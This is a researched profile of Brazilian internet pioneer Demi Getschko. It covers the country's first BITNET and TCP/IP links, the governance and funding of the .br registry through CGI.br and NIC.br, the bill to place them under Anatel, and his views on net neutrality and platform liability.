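# Demi Getschko: His Work on the Brazilian Internet and His Views on Regulation and AI

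## Engineering training and Brazil's first network connections

Demi Getschko is a Brazilian electrical engineer who heads NIC.br, the non-profit that runs the .br internet domain, and has sat on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) since 1995. Before either body existed, he managed the São Paulo data centre where Brazil's first internet packets arrived in January 1991. He is known as a pioneer mostly for his work in that period.

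Getschko's family brought him to Brazil from Trieste in 1954, when he was one. In 1971 he entered the Polytechnic School of the University of São Paulo (USP) to study electrical engineering, and that year he also became an intern at the university's Electronic Computing Centre. His course leaned towards telecommunications, but he recalled in an interview that he always worked on digital systems (Pesquisa FAPESP, *Demi Getschko*, 2014). He described programming at the centre in an essay for the sixtieth anniversary of FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation (FAPESP, *Pioneirismo digital*). Programmers wrote Fortran on punched cards, fed them through noisy readers into a Burroughs B-3500 and collected the results on continuous paper. He graduated in 1975 and joined the centre's staff as an analyst.

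He said in the 2014 interview that he received his master's degree in 1982, but other biographies give 1980. He earned his doctorate from the same school in 1989, according to a notice by the research network AmLight.

Getschko first worked for FAPESP in 1976. The foundation still handled every scholarship and grant on paper. Its new headquarters was not ready for a computer, so it had put a Burroughs 1726 in a small two-storey house on Pirajussara Street, near the university gates. Geraldo Lino de Campos, who ran the computing centre, was working there on a grants-management system called Sirius. Getschko went over three nights a week to write parts of it, working from data that head office sent on paper or tape. Campos had also designed and built circuit boards that doubled the machine's memory. When the headquarters was ready, the team moved the computer across town in a half-open truck,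 with Getschko on board praying it would not rain.

He then went back to the university full-time. In 1985, while the computing centre was being restructured, FAPESP's executive president, Alberto Carvalho da Silva, offered him the job of running the foundation's data centre. The post was modest, with three or four analysts computerising the foundation's paperwork, and it left him time for the doctorate. He stayed until 1996. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Demi Getschko* page gives 1986 as the start of his tenure.

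### Physicists, email and BITNET

Getschko's job came to include networks because physicists wanted email. Many had used it routinely while studying in the United States or Europe, then lost access when they returned to Brazil. *The internet's early days*, a 2011 article in Pesquisa FAPESP, says the first approach to FAPESP began with Philippe Gouffon, a USP physicist who was finishing a postdoctoral stay at Fermilab, the high-energy physics laboratory near Chicago. In 1987 Gouffon learned that Fermilab was willing to connect the university to HEPNet, a network for physicists. He told his colleague Carlos Escobar, who took the idea to Oscar Sala, the physicist who chaired FAPESP's governing board.

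Sala had the authority to act on it. The state's two other public universities, Unicamp and Unesp, also wanted email, and he decided that FAPESP should provide one service for all three. He recalled in 2006 that some people thought the scheme was nonsense. Getschko put together the technical team of mathematician Joseph Moussa, engineer Vilson Sarto and Alberto Gomide, a systems programmer who had written a modified version of the Burroughs operating system at USP.

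On 14 and 15 October 1987, about forty people from universities, funding agencies, government and the state telecommunications company Embratel met at the Polytechnic School. Michael Stanton, a computer scientist at the Catholic University in Rio de Janeiro, chaired the meeting. Getschko recalled learning there that the National Scientific Computing Laboratory in Rio (LNCC) was also seeking an international link and had chosen the same network as his own group, BITNET. He also remembered Tadao Takahashi, the engineer who later led the national research network, being there. Carvalho (2006), in *A trajetória da Internet no Brasil*, a master's thesis built on interviews and the participants' own papers, reports that the organisers invited Takahashi but that he could not come. The error is small after 27 years, but it is a reason to check Getschko's recollections against documents where they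 exist.

Two groups each wanted their own line to the United States because Embratel, which had a monopoly on data communication, did not let customers carry other people's traffic on the lines they leased. Universities also could not budget for Embratel's public data network, Renpac, because it charged by volume. Carvalho describes a meeting in Brasília in April 1988 at which the government's informatics secretariat approved the LNCC's line and declared that any university asking for an individual link abroad would get one. Sharing a single gateway remained difficult, so the institutions went ahead separately. Alexandre Grojsgold of the LNCC told Carvalho that they did not fight over money but had a healthy rivalry over results and being first.

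BITNET, which researchers at the City University of New York and Yale had started in 1981, connected large computers over permanently open telephone lines. When a user typed a message at a terminal, the computer it was attached to stored the whole message and sent it to the next computer on the route when the line was free. Each computer along the way did the same. They found the next computer in a single table of connections, which the network's managers updated once a month. Getschko called this "not very dynamic routing". If a line failed between updates, messages had to wait.

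Each computer had a one-level name, with no dots, and the FAPESP team suggested starting the Brazilian names with "br", as in "brusp" for USP, "bruc" for Unicamp and "brfapesp" for the foundation. Old emails in RNP's *Os primeiros passos para uma rede acadêmica* show Getschko writing as "demi" at the machine BRFAPESP in July 1989.

A message took hours to arrive, and sometimes a day, depending on the queue. FAPESP's line carried 4,800 bits per second, enough to send a letter of 2,000 characters in about three seconds, so nearly all the delay came from waiting behind other people's mail at each stop. A message could make many stops. In *Documentos Históricos*, Paulo Aguiar, a network researcher at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), reproduces a 1989 description of a message from his university to one in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. It went from Rio to Los Angeles, then to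 Fermilab, then back to FAPESP in São Paulo, where it was converted to another mail format and sent to Porto Alegre over Renpac or an ordinary telephone call. The Brazilian links to BITNET did not yet connect with one another inside Brazil. Even so, email was far better than the post, and people enjoyed it. Besides the scientific mailing lists, there were lists for jokes, and Getschko started one about opera.

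The LNCC's link to the University of Maryland opened in September 1988. FAPESP's link to Fermilab followed in October according to Getschko, or in November according to Carvalho and the foundation's anniversary book. Aguiar dates the LNCC link to August 1988 and the FAPESP link to March 1989. Some of the disagreement probably comes from people dating different events, since Carvalho says the FAPESP line worked experimentally from November 1988 and opened officially in April 1989. Everyone agrees on the order. UFRJ came third, in May 1989, with a line to the University of California, Los Angeles.

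The FAPESP team asked to connect five computers to BITNET, at the three universities, the state's Institute of Technological Research and the foundation. BITNET's American managers replied that five new machines in one country looked more like a new sub-network. Gomide proposed calling it the São Paulo Academic Network, or SPAN, but the team discovered that NASA already used that name. They rearranged the letters to make ANSP, the Academic Network at São Paulo. As a sub-network, ANSP could admit new machines without asking permission, and universities in other states began to connect through it.

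### The change to TCP/IP

By the end of 1989, Getschko's team could see that BITNET was declining. It was good for email and mailing lists but poor for anything interactive, such as working on a remote computer. The internet allowed this and was growing much faster.

The networks differed in their protocols, the agreed rules by which computers exchange data. BITNET used IBM's protocols, while the Digital machines FAPESP had bought for its network used DECnet. No manufacturer owned the internet's protocols, TCP/IP. With TCP/IP, the sending computer splits a message into small packets and labels each with the numerical addresses of the sender and recipient. Under the Internet Protocol (IP), machines called routers read the destination and pass each packet one step closer to it. The computers at each end use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) to put the packets back in order and resend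 any that went missing. Getschko (2021) sums up the design in his lecture slides, *Internet conceitos, histórico, impactos*, as a simple core that can grow, with any complexity handled at the edges.

Brazil's informatics secretariat favoured OSI, a family of protocols that rivalled TCP/IP and had formal international standing. It tolerated BITNET as a stopgap but, according to Carvalho, considered TCP/IP unsuitable because no official standards body governed it. Import barriers also made routers hard to get. In 1987, two American agencies gave UFRJ permission to join the internet, but the university had neither a line nor a machine that could route the traffic. Official opposition weakened only in 1990, when the new Collor government began dismantling the informatics policy.

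FAPESP got around the equipment problem by following Fermilab, which planned to move to the Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), a TCP/IP backbone that the US Department of Energy was building. Gomide visited Fermilab in 1990 to learn about the new technology, and the two sides agreed that FAPESP would move too. He then specified Multinet, a program from the American company TGV that allowed a Digital computer to handle TCP/IP and act as a router. Getschko called using a real router the right way to do it, but FAPESP took another year to obtain one.

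The tapes arrived in January 1991, during the foundation's annual shutdown, while Gomide was on holiday. Moussa unpacked them, installed Multinet on FAPESP's VAX computer and got it running, and the first small test packets came through. The team saw the connection as one more network to look after, and nobody kept a copy of the first messages or remembers what they said.

The internet packets used the existing line to Fermilab. It already ran DECnet, with IBM's rules imitated on top so that BITNET mail could pass, and the internet packets travelled over DECnet too. Gomide confirmed this in a message to Fermilab on 6 February 1991, announcing that the link was ready to operate. The message, which Getschko reprints in his essay, is the best evidence for dating the connection. Getschko's own slides give the same day for the first internet traffic, while IX.br (2023), a set of slides from Brazil's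 traffic-exchange project, gives 7 February. The January date in his interviews refers to Moussa's test, so it does not conflict with the February date.

His figures for the line's speed are harder to reconcile with other sources. In 2014 he said that the connection behind the national academic network began as "a poor 64 Kbps line" (64,000 bits per second), then grew to 128 and 256 kbps and finally to 2 Mbps (two million bits per second). The 2011 article in Pesquisa FAPESP, which misprints the unit, gives the speed as 9,600 bits per second when the internet arrived, up from 4,800 the previous September. A later RNP item, *Época magazine features computer from UFRJ*, says that the first packets travelled at 4,800. Both speeds are many times slower than 64 kbps. He was probably thinking of the period when the national network was already running over the link, since Aguiar dates the general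 use of 64 kbps lines from 1992.

### The national network and other accounts

The Ministry of Science and Technology launched the national network, RNP (National Research Network), in September 1989 with Takahashi in charge. In 1990 Takahashi brought in Getschko to coordinate operations and Stanton to coordinate research and development. Getschko recalled that he, Stanton, Grojsgold and Gomide drew up the first backbone in a single meeting at FAPESP. RNP paid for the lines inside Brazil, and FAPESP paid for the international line.

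Takahashi gives RNP's perspective in *Brazil*, a report for the first issue of the Internet Society's newsletter. He writes that the country had been "incredibly late to get plugged into the academic networking world". He credits FAPESP and the LNCC with the BITNET links of 1988 but does not mention the packets of January 1991. He focuses instead on a backbone, then nearing completion, with access points in twelve cities and TCP/IP as its common protocol. He dismisses most institutions' existing connections as too slow and badly engineered, and expects the new backbone to replace them. He mentions FAPESP as the site of the backbone's operations centre.

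The Internet Hall of Fame's *Michael Stanton* page also says the RNP team brought the internet to Brazil in 1992. In *Painel 25 anos do primeiro backbone da RNP*, Stanton (2017) introduces Getschko as one of those responsible for Brazil's first TCP/IP connection, in 1991, so the two men agree about what happened. In 1991 one data centre could exchange packets with the United States, but most Brazilian researchers still had only BITNET. The 1992 backbone put the internet within reach of universities in ten states and the federal capital. Getschko's date for the first connection is sound. RNP's *Carlos Afonso and Liane Tarouco join the Internet Hall of Fame* claims that the first link abroad came with the United Nations environment conference in Rio in 1992. That cannot be right if Gomide's message is genuine, and there is no reason to doubt that it is.

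### The Hall of Fame

The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's standards work, inducted Getschko into its Internet Hall of Fame in Hong Kong on 8 April 2014. He was inducted as a "global connector", a category for people who helped spread the internet around the world. He was the first Brazilian inducted and the second Latin American, after Ida Holz of Uruguay.

Getschko accepted the honour but told Pesquisa FAPESP that naming one person is "absolutely unfair, because the work is always collective". He listed the teams at FAPESP, RNP, the LNCC and UFRJ, and guessed that he had been chosen because he had stayed in the field more or less without a break.

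The events of 1987 to 1991 support Getschko's complaint. Sala committed the foundation's money and name, and Stanton got the competing groups talking. Gomide settled the technical plan with Fermilab, and Moussa made the software work while most people in the building were on holiday. Getschko made a real contribution, but as a manager, by hiring the team and running the centre where the work took place. The Hall of Fame has since partly addressed his complaint. RNP's *How Rio-92 made the country's first Internet network possible* lists four more Brazilian members: Takahashi (2017), Stanton (2019), and in 2021 Carlos Afonso, who helped create the country's first internet service provider, and Liane Tarouco, who wrote its first book on computer networks. Gomide and Moussa are not on the list.

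## How the .br domain is run, governed and paid for

On 18 April 1989, almost two years before the first internet packets reached São Paulo, Jon Postel gave Getschko's team at FAPESP control of .br, the ending for Brazilian internet names. Postel managed the top level of the naming system from the University of Southern California. The team had asked for .br because its network mixed BITNET, HEPNet and several other systems, and it was hard to give the machines adequate names without a shared "last name". Getschko told Pesquisa FAPESP that neither the American nor the Brazilian government had any part in the decision. Postel made it because he thought the people running the academic networks were mature enough to serve the local community.

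No law gave the team this role. That mattered little when the names belonged to a few universities, but it has mattered more since businesses, banks and the government came to depend on .br.

### The naming tree

Domain names form a hierarchy, read from right to left. The team decided which names would sit directly under .br. It put universities there, as in usp.br and unicamp.br, because they had helped build the networks. The government received gov.br, with a subdomain for each state, such as sp.gov.br. The team set aside com.br for businesses, org.br for non-profit organisations and net.br for network infrastructure machines.

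Brazil copied the American practice of using three-letter branches. Britain used two letters, as in co.uk, but Getschko thinks Brazil did better because com.br benefited when .com became famous. Hardly any Brazilian businesses were connected at the time. The registry still adds branches, and in September 2025 it opened api.br, ia.br (for artificial intelligence), social.br and xyz.br.

When someone types usp.br into a browser, the computer needs the site's numerical address to contact it. It sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by the user's internet provider. If the resolver has no recent copy of the answer, it queries one of the root servers, which hold the master list of endings such as .br. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, now coordinates that list. The root server returns the addresses of the .br servers, which NIC.br runs. A .br server then gives the resolver the addresses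 of the university's own name servers, one of which supplies the numerical address. The resolver keeps copies of these answers for a while, so most lookups skip the early steps.

Whoever runs the .br servers therefore has a good deal of power. If NIC.br deleted the entry for usp.br, the university's computers would keep working, but nobody could find them by name once the stored copies of the entry expired.

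### Embratel and the creation of CGI.br

In December 1994 Embratel began offering internet access to the public. All customers would dial the same free number and have email addresses ending in embratel.net.br. The people who ran the academic networks objected that one company would become the Brazilian internet. Tadao Takahashi of RNP, Ivan Moura Campos and Carlos Afonso took the case to Sérgio Motta, the minister responsible for telecommunications.

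They persuaded Motta, who early in 1995 barred Embratel from selling access directly to users. Embratel would supply the regional telephone companies, they would supply independent access providers, and the providers would sell to the public. Newspapers and magazine publishers soon went online, disproving the prediction that Brazilians would ignore a network whose content was all in English.

On 31 May 1995 the government created CGI.br by a joint order of two ministries. The committee left the registration of names and numbers with the FAPESP team. Getschko joined the committee that September.

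A 2003 presidential decree gave CGI.br its present form, with 21 members. Nine represent government bodies and stay until their ministers replace them. Business elects four members, non-profit organisations elect four and the scientific community elects three, all for three-year terms. The last seat is for a recognised expert in internet matters, who is not elected by any sector. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026), the minutes of that year's first meeting, lists Getschko in that seat. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation provides the coordinator, currently Renata Mielli.

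The twelve members from outside government could outvote the nine from government. Getschko said in 2014 that a slim majority had never decided anything. The committee rarely voted, he said, and when it did, the result was more like 20 to 1 or 19 to 2. Speaking of another negotiation, he defined consensus as an outcome that nobody finds unacceptable, though it may displease everyone a little.

A debate about blocking websites and apps shows how this works. According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026), the committee's staff had first presented a technical note on the subject at the end of 2025 and brought it back for fuller discussion. Bianca Kremer, from the non-profit sector, wanted the note to describe blocking as an "exceptional measure", and Bia Barbosa, from the same sector, asked that it recommend that blocks have a basis in law. Getschko said providers should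 tell users when an address was out of reach because of a block and not a technical fault, so that users would not blame the internet. The members approved the amended note unanimously, but they had put off the most divisive question, whether to block sites to stop disinformation. Consensus gives CGI.br's positions wide support, but it can also keep the committee from taking a position on the subjects its members disagree about most.

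The note is not binding, because CGI.br has no regulatory power. Getschko describes its work as producing good standards, running courses and supporting projects. The main exception is its authority over .br, which the government recently expanded. According to a 2025 decree quoted in slides for an IX.br forum, CGI.br receives court orders under Brazil's new child-protection law when they concern the working of .br names. Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, receives the orders meant for telecoms companies. A court still has to decide on any block, and Mielli asked in June for the note to make clear that CGI.br does not impose blocks itself.

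### From FAPESP to NIC.br

At first, registration was free, and FAPESP paid the three or four people who handled it. CGI.br then decided that the registry should support itself and set the price at R$50 to register a name and R$50 a year, equivalent to the new American charge. FAPESP treated the registry as a research project to keep the fees separate from its own money.

This worked until 2000, when Francisco Landi, a director of the foundation, pointed out at a CGI.br meeting that the project had lasted five years, the longest FAPESP allowed. The registry moved to its own building beside the Pinheiros River in 2001. But FAPESP's tax number was still on every bill, so people in trademark disputes over domain names sued the foundation too, although it existed to fund research.

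In 2002 Moura Campos, by then CGI.br's coordinator, concluded that a separate organisation should collect the fees and carry the legal risk. The committee decided to create a non-profit, NIC.br, to do this. NIC.br has carried out CGI.br's decisions since December 2005, and Getschko has headed it from the start.

Getschko had left FAPESP in 1996 but kept his seat on the committee, and he worked as chief technology officer of the news agency Agência Estado and of the internet provider iG. The world's country-code registries elected him to the board of ICANN. He remembers serving for five years, while ICANNWiki dates his two terms from 2005 to June 2009. For most of that time he was also running the .br registry. He considers ICANN's job narrow but important, and thinks it is a weakness that ICANN is subject to Californian law, because an odd ruling by a local judge could affect the whole internet.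 He also teaches computer architecture at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP).

### What the fees pay for

*PL 4557/2024*, a bill to change how .br is governed, gives a figure of 5.3 million registered names (Câmara, 2024). The total grew by 2.6% in 2025, according to NIC.br's *Relatório Anual 2025*, which makes about 5.4 million. Domain fees brought in R$193.6 million that year, or roughly R$36 a name. Although this is an average rather than the list price, it is well below the original R$50, even before adjusting for three decades of inflation.

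The registry, with 110 employees, is the core of NIC.br. It reported no interruption in 2025 to the servers that answer queries for .br. The organisation also does a good deal that a domain registry need not do:

- CERT.br, a team of eight, helps Brazilian networks to deal with security incidents. People reported 548,734 to it in 2025.
- IX.br runs exchange points in 39 places, where local networks pass traffic straight to one another instead of paying to send it over long distances. Combined traffic peaked at 46.6 terabits per second in October 2025, and the São Paulo exchange is the largest in the world by both traffic and number of participants.
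- Cetic.br produces the national statistics on who uses the internet and how.

NIC.br also distributes Brazil's official time to computers, and money from CGI.br has helped fund AI research centres. People who register a name under com.br are therefore also paying for a range of public services. Few Brazilians would object to most of these services, but no legislature voted on the spending.

NIC.br spent R$279 million in 2025 and finished the year with a surplus of R$105.8 million, most of it from R$90.2 million in net financial income on its savings. At the end of the year it held about R$833 million in securities, enough to cover about three years of spending. About R$209 million of this is money that customers have paid in advance, and NIC.br is also building a data centre outside São Paulo. Even so, the reserve is large for a non-profit whose income depends on being the only source of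 .br names.

### Who should control .br

Silas Câmara, a federal deputy, introduced the bill in November 2024. It would place CGI.br under Anatel and make Anatel responsible for the .br registry, which the regulator could run itself or hand to a public body or a non-profit. Câmara concedes that CGI.br and NIC.br have done the work well, but he objects to their legal standing. He argues that only a decree set up the committee in its present form, that its internal rules govern a resource the whole country needs, and that neither body regularly accounts to an outside supervisor.

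CGI.br replied in April 2025 with its *Nota Pública sobre o Projeto de Lei nº 4.557/2024*, complaining that nobody had consulted it about the bill. It points out that it publishes its minutes, that NIC.br publishes its accounts, and that government members of CGI.br must fill three of the seven seats on NIC.br's board. Anatel already has a seat on the committee. CGI.br also argues that the regulation of cables and telephone networks should be kept separate from the management of names and protocols, as happens internationally, because companies that own infrastructure and companies that offer services over it are increasingly in dispute.

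CGI.br has the stronger argument on secrecy, since the annual report contains a full balance sheet and a clean opinion from the auditors EY, and the minutes record who said what. The bill's case on accountability has some merit, because two of the three full members of the council that checks NIC.br's accounts also sit on CGI.br, as do most members of NIC.br's board. The bill would also bring NIC.br under Brazil's freedom of information law, which would require it to answer requests instead of publishing only what it chooses.

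The weaker part of the bill is its remedy. Congress could give CGI.br a firm basis in law, and its accounts an outside supervisor, without making it subordinate to the telecoms regulator. The number of seats would change less than the bill's opponents suggest:

| | CGI.br today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 9 | 8 |
| Congress | 0 | 2 |
| Business | 4 | 4 |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 | 4 |
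| Science and technology | 3 | 4 |
| Recognised expertise | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 22 |
| Who coordinates | Ministry of Science | Anatel |

Members from outside the state would keep a majority, with 12 of the 22 seats. But the committee would answer to Anatel, so they would lose their independence and their majority would give them much less power.

Several organizations have backed CGI.br. The Internet Society's *Protect and Promote Collaborative Internet Governance in Brazil* (2025), an open letter to lawmakers, warns that the bill would endanger a model that has kept the network stable and open. LACNIC, which distributes internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, also wrote in support and raised concerns about two other bills. *Manifesto do setor de TI sobre o PL 4557/2024* (2025), from the software industry group ABES, calls the bill unconstitutional because a member of Congress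 may not propose changes to the structure of the executive.

Some of this support comes from organizations with ties to Getschko or NIC.br. The Internet Society put Getschko in its Hall of Fame, and a conference biography lists him as vice-president of its Brazilian chapter. NIC.br provides LACNIC with engineering and hosting. The National Human Rights Council (CNDH) also opposes the bill, as a threat to fundamental rights, in its *Nota Pública em defesa da governança democrática da Internet* (2025). Its support carries more weight because it is a public body with no evident stake in the registry.

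The bill would end Getschko's time on the committee, though it does not name him. It would abolish his seat, which is reserved for recognised expertise, and bar current members from reappointment. CGI.br replied that its non-governmental members win their seats in open elections for three-year terms. That is true of all twelve except Getschko, who has been a member since 1995. The committee's members elect the board of the organisation he runs.

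In his favour, he is one of 21 members of a committee that seldom decides anything narrowly, and the registry has worked well under him. An expert who owes nothing to any sector may also be useful when the sectors disagree. But his good record at NIC.br is a stronger reason to keep him there than to give him a permanent place on the committee that directs it, since another engineer could bring the expertise.

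Anatel has been extending its reach without waiting for the bill. In early April 2025, its board approved the repeal of Norm 4 (CGI.br, 2025), citing a 2023 law and the general telecommunications law. Norm 4, which dates from the same year as Motta's order to Embratel, treats internet access as a service separate from telecommunications and so outside Anatel's authority. The Internet Society argues that the repeal exceeds Anatel's powers and could concentrate control of the internet. The repeal would not by itself bring the .br registry under Anatel, but CGI.br's case for staying separate from the regulator depends on the same distinction between internet access and telecommunications.

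Komaitis, in *O golpe silencioso contra a Internet no Brasil*, describes a "political power grab" by Anatel, a regulator whose traditional field is losing importance. NIC.br republished the article on its site. Anatel's own explanation for seeking to coordinate national cybersecurity policy in June 2026 is more ordinary. Gustavo Borges, one of its senior officials, told Bucco (2026), in *Anatel explica por que quer coordenar a cibersegurança do país*, that its regulatory structure, national reach and telecoms experience qualified it for the job.

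Getschko presented NIC.br's case to the Senate on 30 June 2026. His slides, *Contribuições para a Discussão sobre o Marco Legal da Cibersegurança* (Getschko, 2026), rely on a public note that CGI.br issued in November 2025. In them, he calls for cooperation between sectors and decentralised risk management, and reminds senators that Brazil already has a security response team, CERT.br.

The 2003 arrangement was still in force that month. Bucco (2026) reported in *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br* that the government had just published rules for choosing the committee's next business, non-profit and scientific members. Getschko's seat was not up for election.

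## His case on neutrality, liability and platform rules

Getschko's views on internet law start from the end-to-end principle, which holds that the routers between sender and receiver should forward packets regardless of their contents. In his 2014 interview with Pesquisa FAPESP, he described the middle of the network as a big dispatcher. If one person is in Australia and another in Brazil, he said, nobody between them has the right to interfere with their packets, or with the services and protocols they use.

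This also lets anyone launch a service without permission. TCP/IP is an open standard, and the network treats packets from a new service like any others. "No one asked if they could launch Twitter or Facebook," he said. In an interview by Gonçalves (2014) for the magazine ComCiência, he said that people can try out an idea online first, while a Brazilian who wants to start a TV station needs a frequency, a power limit and a channel concession before finding out whether the idea is any good.

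Net neutrality protects this freedom. Getschko agrees that a connection of ten megabits per second should cost more than one of one megabit, but he objects to selling only part of the internet, such as a cheap package with nothing but email or YouTube. He believes a customer on a slow line should be able to reach everything that a customer on a fast line can, even if a film takes longer to load. He calls the partial package a "walled garden" and compares it to cable television, whose subscribers may never hear of a new channel outside their plan. Someone with an email-only connection could have missed the arrival of Twitter in the same way.

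He accepts some exceptions to neutrality. Brazilian providers closed port 25, a standard channel for sending email, because spammers were abusing it. He also defended filtering certain addresses to stop hijacked computers from attacking particular sites. He told Gonçalves that these filters deal with a specific threat and do not single out people or content, but that each exception needs careful examination or the whole principle will be lost.

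Getschko also insists that platforms are not the internet. At the end of 2023 he told Congresso em Foco (2023) that the internet ends at the protocol layer, and that even the web is built on top of it. Some of what people build there is excellent and some is not, and he wants it debated separately from the internet itself, so a law aimed at Facebook should not change how packets travel.

Getschko has not always separated the internet from the services that run on it in the same way. In 2014 he said that a leak of stored email would be the internet's fault, and he also blamed the internet for companies helping the Chinese government identify bloggers. His 2023 definition excludes email services and blogging companies from the internet. This definition is clearer and more useful to lawmakers. It also makes the internet very easy to defend, because almost everything people complain about happens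 in services that run on top of the protocols.

### Blaming the author

Under the seventh of the ten principles that CGI.br adopted in 2009, action against wrongdoing online should target the people ultimately responsible, not the means of access and transport. Getschko compares this to the mail, where someone who receives an offensive letter does not blame the postman.

Getschko's example of a court getting this wrong is a case from about seven years before the 2014 interview, in which a judge took all of YouTube offline in Brazil over one video. The video, filmed on a beach, showed the model and television presenter Daniella Cicarelli, and a lawsuit sought its removal. The shutdown also blocked a huge number of unrelated videos. Getschko took no position on the video itself. He thought that its maker should answer for any abuse, and that a court could order YouTube to remove that one video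 if this was technically feasible.

The Cicarelli order was plainly too broad, but that does not settle whether YouTube should have been liable. Getschko opposes making providers automatically responsible for everything they host because he predicts they would censor themselves, removing even ordinary pages when someone who disliked them complained, for fear of a lawsuit. He told Gonçalves that people would also be afraid to start blogs if the law treated a blog's owner as an accomplice when a reader posted an outrageous comment.

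The postman comparison works well for a broadband provider but less well for YouTube, which stores and recommends videos. The seventh principle has the same limit, since it protects access and transport and does not mention services like YouTube.

### The Marco Civil and NETmundial

The Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 law on rights and duties online, adopted both neutrality and limited liability. Under Article 19, a social network or other online service was liable for what a user published only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. The article's stated purpose is to secure free expression and prevent censorship, as ARTIGO 19 (2025) notes. (That is a free-expression organisation named after an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not the Brazilian one.)

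The rule had two exceptions, according to *From Shield to Scrutiny* (Massaro and Reis, 2025). One covered intimate images published without consent, which a service had to remove once the victim notified it, so even the law Getschko defends does not always require a court order. This exception might well have applied to the Cicarelli video.

He told Gonçalves that he would not describe the Marco Civil as regulation. In his view, it protected the internet's founding principles from excessive or badly designed future rules. He did not expect it to improve security or bring more people online directly.

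Pesquisa FAPESP reports that he actively helped draft the law, but neither 2014 interview identifies a clause as his. His clearest contribution was through CGI.br, since he traces the law's three pillars (neutrality, privacy and the proper assignment of responsibility) to the committee's ten principles. He praised Alessandro Molon, the deputy who presented the bill, for fighting to keep those pillars, and said the public had sent in more than 2,000 contributions.

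Getschko helped negotiate and write the final document of NETmundial, an international meeting on internet governance held in São Paulo in late April 2014, the month the Marco Civil became law. The document does not contain the word "neutrality". He said that Americans, Europeans and Indians meant different things by the word, and that someone would always reject another person's definition without knowing what it was. The negotiators kept the end-to-end principle instead. This was a sensible way to reach agreement, but the general principle is less useful to a regulator deciding whether a company may sell an email-only plan.

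### False news and privacy

In 2021 Lucia Santaella, a colleague at PUC-SP, asked Getschko about the common view that only strict laws on social networks could stop false news. He replied that he was very afraid of hasty legislation that would do more harm than good (Santaella (2021), in *Entrevista com Demi Getschko*). He said false news had always existed, though the internet made it much easier to spread and exposed plenty of victims to it. He thought it was dangerous to let platforms control it, since they already had too much power.

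He wanted people to be free to write whatever they liked and then to answer for any damage. He argued that preventive measures usually amount to censorship, and that spying on everyone to prevent wrongdoing reverses the presumption of innocence. He thought the only truly promising remedy was to teach readers to take what they receive "with a grain of salt".

Rodrigo Mesquita, a journalist who worked with Getschko at Agência Estado, objects to that remedy. His article opens *O Jornalismo entre a Sobrevivência e a Relevância* (2025), the proceedings of a seminar at the University of São Paulo's Institute of Advanced Studies (IEA). He calls it a fallacy to treat ordinary citizens as if they had a duty to understand algorithms and sponsored posts. He also wants media education, but as a large public effort that platforms help to support. Another weakness of Getschko's approach is that it depends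 on finding the author, which is difficult when the author is anonymous or lives abroad.

This may be why he does not treat privacy as absolute. He told Santaella that Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, could go too far and hide information that the public needs. He gave the example of domain registration, where the registry accepts what people declare about themselves and displays it. If someone registers a name under another person's identity and uses it to attack others, the public record helps protect the impersonated person from blame. He concluded that privacy needs to be balanced with accountability and transparency.

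### Platforms that choose what people see

Social networks do more than deliver messages. In CGI.br's *Revista .br* (2026), Fernanda Campagnucci, who directs the research centre InternetLab, points out that they promote posts and advertisements, remove content under their own rules and select what each person receives. A company that reads what people send and spreads the most provocative messages can hardly claim to be a mere carrier like the postal service.

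Getschko accepts at least part of this. He told Congresso em Foco that the traditional postman is blameless because he does not know what he is carrying. But someone who knows the contents and passes them to a person other than the addressee, he said, becomes a sender and can be held legally liable. The columnist applied the comparison to Meta and Alphabet, though Getschko named no company in that passage. If the comparison applies to feeds that recommend strangers' posts, he has conceded much of the opposing case. However, his test does not settle whether a company "knows" the contents of a post that its software promotes but no employee has read.

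CGI.br's *Tipologia de provedores de aplicação e responsabilidade civil aplicável* distinguishes providers by function, separating classic intermediaries, which transport or store data without interfering with it, from services that actively connect people and content. The committee's public notes differ in how far they apply this distinction. In *Nota pública reconhecendo a importância do disposto no art. 19*, CGI.br defends the article exactly as written. In *Nota pública sobre a constitucionalidade do Artigo 19 do Marco Civil*, issued as the Supreme Court prepared to hear a challenge, it defends the article for providers in general but asks for wider liability for social networks, on the grounds that they are not neutral. When the case was heard, a lawyer for CGI.br and NIC.br asked the court to uphold the article. According to Cappi and Oms (2023), in *Sistematização das contribuições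 à consulta sobre regulação de plataformas digitais*, Getschko belonged to the committee's working group on platforms.

In June 2025, the court instead ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it no longer sufficiently protected fundamental rights and democracy. For most unlawful content, a platform can now be liable if it fails to act after a notification, as it already could with intimate images. The court-order rule still applies to crimes against honour, such as defamation, according to ARTIGO 19. The law firm Baker McKenzie says platforms now also have a duty of care for certain types of content, which makes them answerable for systemic failures. The ruling applies only to future cases, according to STF's summary of the decision, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*.

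The judges unanimously settled the final wording on 17 June 2026, after an earlier split, and gave platforms 60 days to comply (Coutinho (2026), in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*). The new rules stand until Congress passes its own law. Personal email and closed online meetings, the services that most resemble Getschko's postman, keep the old protection.

No public comment by Getschko on the ruling has surfaced, but he predicted in 2014 that a provider would remove an ordinary page as soon as someone complained, and that prediction applies directly to the ruling. João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, doubts that this is the main danger. He told *Revista .br* that platforms had commercial reasons to keep content up and no incentive to protect users, so the risk of removing too much seemed no greater than the risk of removing too little.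 Neither man offers figures, and data on what platforms have removed since the deadline would be better evidence than either argument. The court avoided part of the danger by keeping the court-order rule for defamation, since complaints about ordinary criticism are likely to allege defamation.

In August 2025, two months after the first ruling, CGI.br published ten new principles for regulating social networks, after a consultation that drew about 300 contributions. One is interoperability, which would let users move their data to another service and could let people on different networks talk to each other, as Gmail and Hotmail users do. This fits Getschko's dislike of walled gardens. The principle of "prevention and responsibility" is harder to reconcile with his 2021 objection to measures taken in advance.

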